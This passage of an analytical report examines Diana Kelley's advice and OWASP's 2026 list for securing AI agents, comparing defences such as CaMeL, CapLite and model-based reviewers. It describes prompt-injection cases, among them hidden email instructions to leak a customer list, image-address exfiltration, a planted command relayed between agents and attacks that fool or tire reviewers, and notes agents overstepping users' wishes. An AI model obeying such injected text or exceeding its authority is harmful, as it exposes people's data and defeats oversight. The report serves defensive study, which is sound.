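Sensitive information disclosure is the entry where Invicti reports full agreement between votes and incidents. If it came second in both, combining the ranks alone would give it a score of 2 and put it first overall. Injection ranks first because of the experts, so OWASP must have combined something finer than ranks, such as each risk's share of the vote, or counted the experts' lead for injection in some other way.

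OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect". It argues that security teams fight injection so hard that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", so the count understates the risk. That may well be true, but the count would also be low if criminals found stolen passwords easier to use, or if victims never noticed the injected text. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in products that many customers share, so an attack on one company's home-built assistant would rarely appear in them. Classification may also lower the count. ForcedLeak fits four of the ten categories, and a classifier limited to one might reasonably file it under sensitive information disclosure.

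The explanation also fails to account for data leaks, which companies work hard to prevent but which still rank near the top of the incident record. It is also odd to use a low count to justify ranking injection first if a high count would have justified the same ranking. Wilson says that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, so if defences do explain the low count, most of the effect probably comes from protection around the model.

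Figures on attempted attacks would help settle this, as would a comparison between companies with strong and weak defences. If OWASP is right, the weakly defended companies should suffer many more successful injections. Surveys are a poor substitute for this data. Cross cites an October 2026 survey by the security company IRONSCALES, in which most enterprises deploying agents had already had a security incident involving an agent. That suggests the public databases miss many incidents, but it isn't evidence that injection caused them.

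Expert judgement, tests and demonstrations like ForcedLeak support Kelley's emphasis on injection. Like OWASP's ranking, though, it does not yet have support from a count of actual incidents.

Her claim is better supported for excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third, because both the votes and the incidents point to what agents are able to do. OWASP's category covers only powers beyond what an agent's task requires. In the ReversingLabs article, Larry Maccherone of the software company Lumenize objected to the ranking, arguing that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own faults and that restricting it leaves a company less secure. But an agent whose task is to repair a system needs the power to change it, so the category doesn't cover that power. It would cover the same power in an agent that summarises email.

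Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom of the list, but it was near the top in the incident record. This was the widest gap for any risk on the list, and the opposite of the pattern for injection. Invicti gives the example of an engineer who spends hours looking for a vulnerability that a coding assistant reported but that does not exist. The damage can be much worse if an agent with access to live systems acts on such an error. Kelley takes this risk more seriously than most of the voters seem to. On the Alice podcast, she described research in which people sometimes trusted an AI over what they believed or saw, and said that software that acts on a model's predictions raises further problems of trust. Her mission statement example may therefore be closer to the most common kind of failure than her deleted database example, although many of the recorded errors probably began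 with the model rather than an attacker.

Improper output handling fell from fifth place to last, even though OWASP widened the category to include the kind of automatic loading that ForcedLeak used. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that it dropped "because everything above it got more urgent", not because it had become safe. According to Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a diagram in the OWASP document arranges the risks in rings, with ways in on the outside, harms at the centre and amplifiers between them. Excessive agency and improper output handling are both amplifiers, but a company that worked down the list in order would reach excessive agency third and improper output handling last. The ForcedLeak attacker needed both improper output handling and the top-ranked risk.

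OWASP's advice in the 2026 edition, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled", closely matches what Kelley had said on the podcast four months earlier. Wilson, who has moved toward the same view, told ReversingLabs that when the list began, injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection, which careful developers could largely avoid, but that this assumption proved false. Their agreement with Kelley is not independent confirmation, because she belongs to the community that writes OWASP's guidance and helped found AIVSS, a severity-scoring project that is one of the nine frameworks to which the new edition maps its risks.

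## What she tells companies to do, and how well it holds up

If every model can be fooled, a company has to decide what to build around the one it has. Kelley has given her advice on this piecemeal, in interviews and talks since 2025. This section presents it in the order a company would need it.

### Before deployment

Kelley told Security magazine in September 2025 that companies should begin with a full inventory of the AI they already have, and do it soon, while many agent projects were still trials. In CIO Influence's *Interview with Diana Kelley*, she says the inventory should record where each AI tool runs, who uses it and what data it touches, and should go to the risk committee as a standing report. She also wants a quarterly review of the connections between online services, because an attacker can exploit access that somebody granted two years ago and forgot. The inventory extends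 her 2024 recommendation to list the parts inside each AI system.

A company's list of the AI tools it uses goes out of date when an employee signs up for another one. Kelley described three controls for shadow AI to TechNadu: approved tools good enough that staff have little reason to look elsewhere, a written policy with training, and software that discovers and monitors AI use, which her employer, Noma, sells.

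On the Alice podcast, Kelley suggested that security chiefs work out with each new project's owner what the company would lose if somebody abused the system, then bring executives a plan and a date for fixing the worst exposures. She advises against telling executives that "AI is insecure". The business, legal, privacy, security, engineering and data science teams then all have a say in a "go/no-go" review before launch. By then the company should have named who checks data quality, who approves deployment and who watches the system afterwards.

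Kelley has doubts about such gates herself. She told Alice that staff now create new applications and agents every day, so stopping each one for a discussion is "pretty difficult". She said this is why visibility and monitoring matter so much. A company could address this difficulty by reserving the full review for agents that can send messages, spend money or change records, but she does not make that distinction.

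### In design and in operation

Kelley tells companies to design their systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed, to put controls in the software around the model, and to keep a person in the loop. She compares an agent to an intern to explain how far its access should be limited.

Once the system exists, a red team should attack it in a pilot and keep attacking it in a staging environment, a copy that customers do not use. The security team records what normal behaviour looks like and sets alerts only for departures that carry real risk, so that false alarms do not bury the analysts. Kelley told TechNadu which departures she looks for:

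- a spike in prompts unlike any the system has received before
- answers that drift toward outliers
- unexpected data in the answers of a retrieval system, especially data from outside sources
- answers that would help an attacker, such as malicious links or the names of internal systems

### The advice applied to the email assistant

Suppose the sales assistant can read the inbox, search all customer records and send replies. A stranger's email asks about a refund and contains a hidden instruction to send back the customer list.

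| Control | What it would stop | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and approved tools | Attacks on assistants that nobody in security knew about | Any attack on the approved assistant |
| Threat model and launch review | Powers the job does not need, such as deleting databases | Attacks that the reviewers did not think of |
| Permission to draft but not send | Replies that no employee has seen | False summaries; bad drafts that an employee sends |
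| Searches limited to the sender's own record | Theft of the customer list | Theft of one record by someone who forges that customer's address |
| No images from outside sites | Theft through an image address, as in ForcedLeak | Data in the text of a reply |
| Filter on incoming mail | Injections that resemble known ones | New wordings |
| Red-teaming | Weaknesses that the testers find and the company fixes | The rest |
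| Monitoring | Repeated attacks | Often the first theft |

The limit on searches protects best against this attack because it works even when the model completely obeys the attacker. A limit on recipients would help much less. In email, the attacker is often the person the employee wants to answer, so the stolen list would go to a permitted address.

Kelley's first warning sign suits direct attacks better than this one. The employee types an ordinary request for a summary, and the strange text arrives in an email, where almost every message is new. Unexpected retrieved data is a better clue, since the assistant doesn't need every customer's record to answer a refund question. But software has to check for it before the reply is sent, because an analyst who reads the alert the next morning can only measure the loss.

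### Separating instructions from data

"Put the controls outside" leaves open what to build. Researchers have proposed several designs, and CaMeL, from 2025, is among the strictest. In the email assistant it would work like this:

1. A planning model receives only the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program, for instance to fetch the latest message, extract the question, look up the order and draft a reply.
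2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the question.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call it can check the company's rules, such as a ban on sending private data to people with no right to read it.

The hidden instruction can corrupt what the second model extracts, but it cannot add a step to a program that the first model wrote without reading the email.

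*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested the design on teams of agents with five different models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded against them 36.1% and 24.6% of the time, but only 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

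On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL's protection lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. A company with a strong model would lose a good deal of useful work to remove a risk that barely shows up in this benchmark. The argument for accepting that loss rests on attacks the benchmark does not contain, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that adaptive attackers have beaten every frontier model in large-scale tests.

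They also found a gap in protection when one agent hands work to another. In one test, an attacker planted a command in a database of job applicants. A coordinating agent pasted a summary from the database into its instructions to a second agent, which was supposed to post the summary on Slack. The second agent treated the whole text as its user's request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, although every agent was running CaMeL. Passing data through a separate channel stopped all such attacks in the benchmark but lowered task success by another 3.2 points. A company that follows Kelley's advice has to protect these handoffs as well as each agent.

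Cheaper models pay more. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, compared five defences on 15 models with downloadable weights, most of them small.

| Defence | What limits the agent | Normal tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside the model | 59.4% | 16.66% |
| Progent | A permission policy the model writes | 43.8% | 4.85% |
| IPIGuard | A plan of tool calls the model writes | 40.1% | 3.12% |
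| DRIFT | A plan and checklist the model writes | 35.7% | 1.54% |
| CaMeL | A program the model writes | 24.9% | 0.14% |
| CapLite | Fixed rules in ordinary code | 28.1% | 0% |

In the first three defences, the agent's own model writes the rules that the software then enforces, so the model's mistakes let attacks in. CaMeL's mistakes mostly make tasks fail instead. On one model, 68% of runs ended without a usable program. CapLite doesn't let the model write the rules. Before the agent reads any outside text, CapLite sets every action that will change something, and it allows a message only to a recipient whom the user has named or confirmed.

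That rule fits the email assistant badly. "Reply to this customer" contains no address, so CapLite would ask the employee to confirm one. CapLite also leaves the message text unconstrained, so a confirmed reply to the attacker could still contain other customers' data. CaMeL's check on private data could block that reply, but only if the company has written a rule for it. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any such rules.

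*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that such rules matter a great deal. With CaMeL's policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the system became far less useful. The paper also describes a design called Randori that kept nearly perfect security without losing usefulness, so the trade-off may not be permanent. Any design will probably still struggle when the user tells the agent to read a document and do exactly what it says, because the document's instructions are then the user's instructions.

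### Filters that are also models

Many of the controls that companies can buy contain their own language model. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that in commercial agents the only alternative to asking the user is often a second model that reviews the first one's actions. An attacker may be able to fool the second model too.

Engineers can make this harder by controlling what the reviewer reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer for the company's coding agent. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the outside text the agent has read. To pass review, an injected instruction therefore has to produce an action that looks like something the user wanted. A separate filter scans incoming text and adds a warning when it finds a likely attack.

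The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's wishes with no attacker involved, though 52 cases are too few for a precise rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. That mistake would matter in the email assistant, where a reviewer would have to judge how much an employee authorises by writing "sort out this refund".

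Trajectory Labs later tested injection itself, in a study Anthropic paid for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against three Claude models with the safeguards on. This is weak evidence for the safeguards, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models had succeeded only 0.09% of the time without them. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review, so the review stopped roughly 70% of otherwise successful attacks. OpenAI has since updated the review.

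Filters can also interfere with legitimate work. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o, now an old model, completed 61% of its tasks while under attack, and only 32% when a detector was added. Newer filters raise fewer false alarms, but a sales team would soon switch off a filter that hid customers' messages.

Rules enforced by ordinary code seem harder to get around with deceptive text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested an attack written to deceive the model behind Progent's policies, and the success rate stayed at about 2–4%. Adaptive attacks have reached success rates above 90% against defences that rely on the model's own reading of the text. The comparison involves a single handmade attack, so it supports Kelley's preference for controls outside the model but doesn't settle whether they work better.

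### People who approve everything

Kelley asks for "strong human-in-the-loop controls". In the TechNadu interview, she also explains how to protect security analysts from alert fatigue. Employees who approve an agent's actions tire in the same way.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its requests, but most requests are harmless, so that rate alone is weak evidence that users are careless. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor insert one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify making the reviewer its default. Even so, the set-up alone is unlikely to explain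 so wide a gap.

Rules that people write in advance do not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the agent's requests. About 60% of the actions that went beyond the task were carried out in this group, 20 percentage points more than among people who judged every action separately.

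Yan's participants still caught far more than Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were out of bounds, while the testers saw one bad command in a long run of good ones. Real attacks on an email assistant would also be rare, so the testers' lower figure is probably the better guide.

Closer attention from reviewers would not always be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action a person is asked to approve may not contain the information they need to judge it. An employee checking a polite draft that includes a small picture cannot tell that the picture's address contains customer data. Attackers may also exploit the approval step. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks that wear reviewers down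 or show them harmless-looking summaries.

Approval works best when requests are rare and the screen shows exactly what will be changed or sent outside the company. The email assistant could ask only before it writes to a new address or pays a large refund.

### What narrow permissions cost

If an assistant can only draft replies, the employee has to click to send each one, which is a small burden. The same limit would defeat the purpose of an agent that settles refunds overnight. In the CapLite tests, Progent's policies blocked between 25% and 77% of the changes that agents tried to make under attack, but they also disrupted normal work. Some of that disruption came from small models writing poor policies. A company that writes the permissions itself, for one well-defined job, should see less of it.

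Kelley's comparison of an agent to an intern is useful on the agent's first day but less so later. Interns earn wider access by doing good work for months. An agent that has handled ordinary mail well for months has shown that it is competent, but not how it will respond to an attack that nobody has sent yet.

### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, ten days after Kelley's keynote, CISA (2026), the American civilian cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). The agencies have no AI security product to sell, and their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), supports most of Kelley's recommendations: minimal privileges, containment, red-teaming, monitoring and human approval. The agencies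 say that input controls, including injection filters, can "partially mitigate" many common risks. One of their examples of excessive permission is an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

The guidance is more precise than Kelley about how to build these controls:

- The system's designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, never the agent.
- Agents receive credentials for high-impact actions only when they need them.
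- The software checks permission at every request, because an attacker can exploit an approval left over from start-up.
- Agents cannot write to the logs, and a person must approve any request to delete them.
- The company can return the system to an earlier, safe version.

The agencies are also much more cautious than Kelley about whether to use agents. They tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and to consider simpler automation or dropping the task. That advice would probably rule out an assistant with access to every customer's record. Kelley wants security teams to help the business adopt agents safely, and she told Security magazine that early adopters include banks that use them to detect fraud.

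The test results favour the agencies where an agent has broad access, because every defence above either lets some attacks through or sacrifices useful work. But the guidance does not define low risk, and a company would need something like Kelley's threat model to decide what qualifies. It also lists dozens of practices without ranking them, which is little help to a firm that can adopt only a few. Its advice to widen an agent's access gradually has the same weakness as the intern comparison unless each review tests the agent against new attacks.

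### Which advice a company can act on

Kelley's most specific advice is about management. A security chief could start next week on the inventory report, the quarterly review of connections, the three shadow AI controls and the list of named owners. None of these prevents an injection, but without them a company doesn't know which assistants it needs to protect.

Her technical advice is sound but general. An engineer can't tell from "limit blast radius" or "build layered controls", both from the SANS abstract, which permissions to remove, and her warning signs come without thresholds. For the email assistant, a company would have to turn this advice into rules that software can enforce: the assistant may read only one employee's mailbox, look up only the sender's record, and load nothing from outside sites, and it must ask a person before writing to a new address or paying more than a fixed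 sum.
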